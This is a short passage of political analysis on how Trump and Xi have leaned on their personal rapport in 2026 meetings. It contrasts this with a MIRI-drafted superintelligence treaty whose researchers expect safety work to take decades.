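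Trump and Xi have so far relied heavily on their personal relationship. They met three times in 2026 and were due to meet again in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the researchers who drafted the MIRI treaty think making superintelligence safe might take decades.
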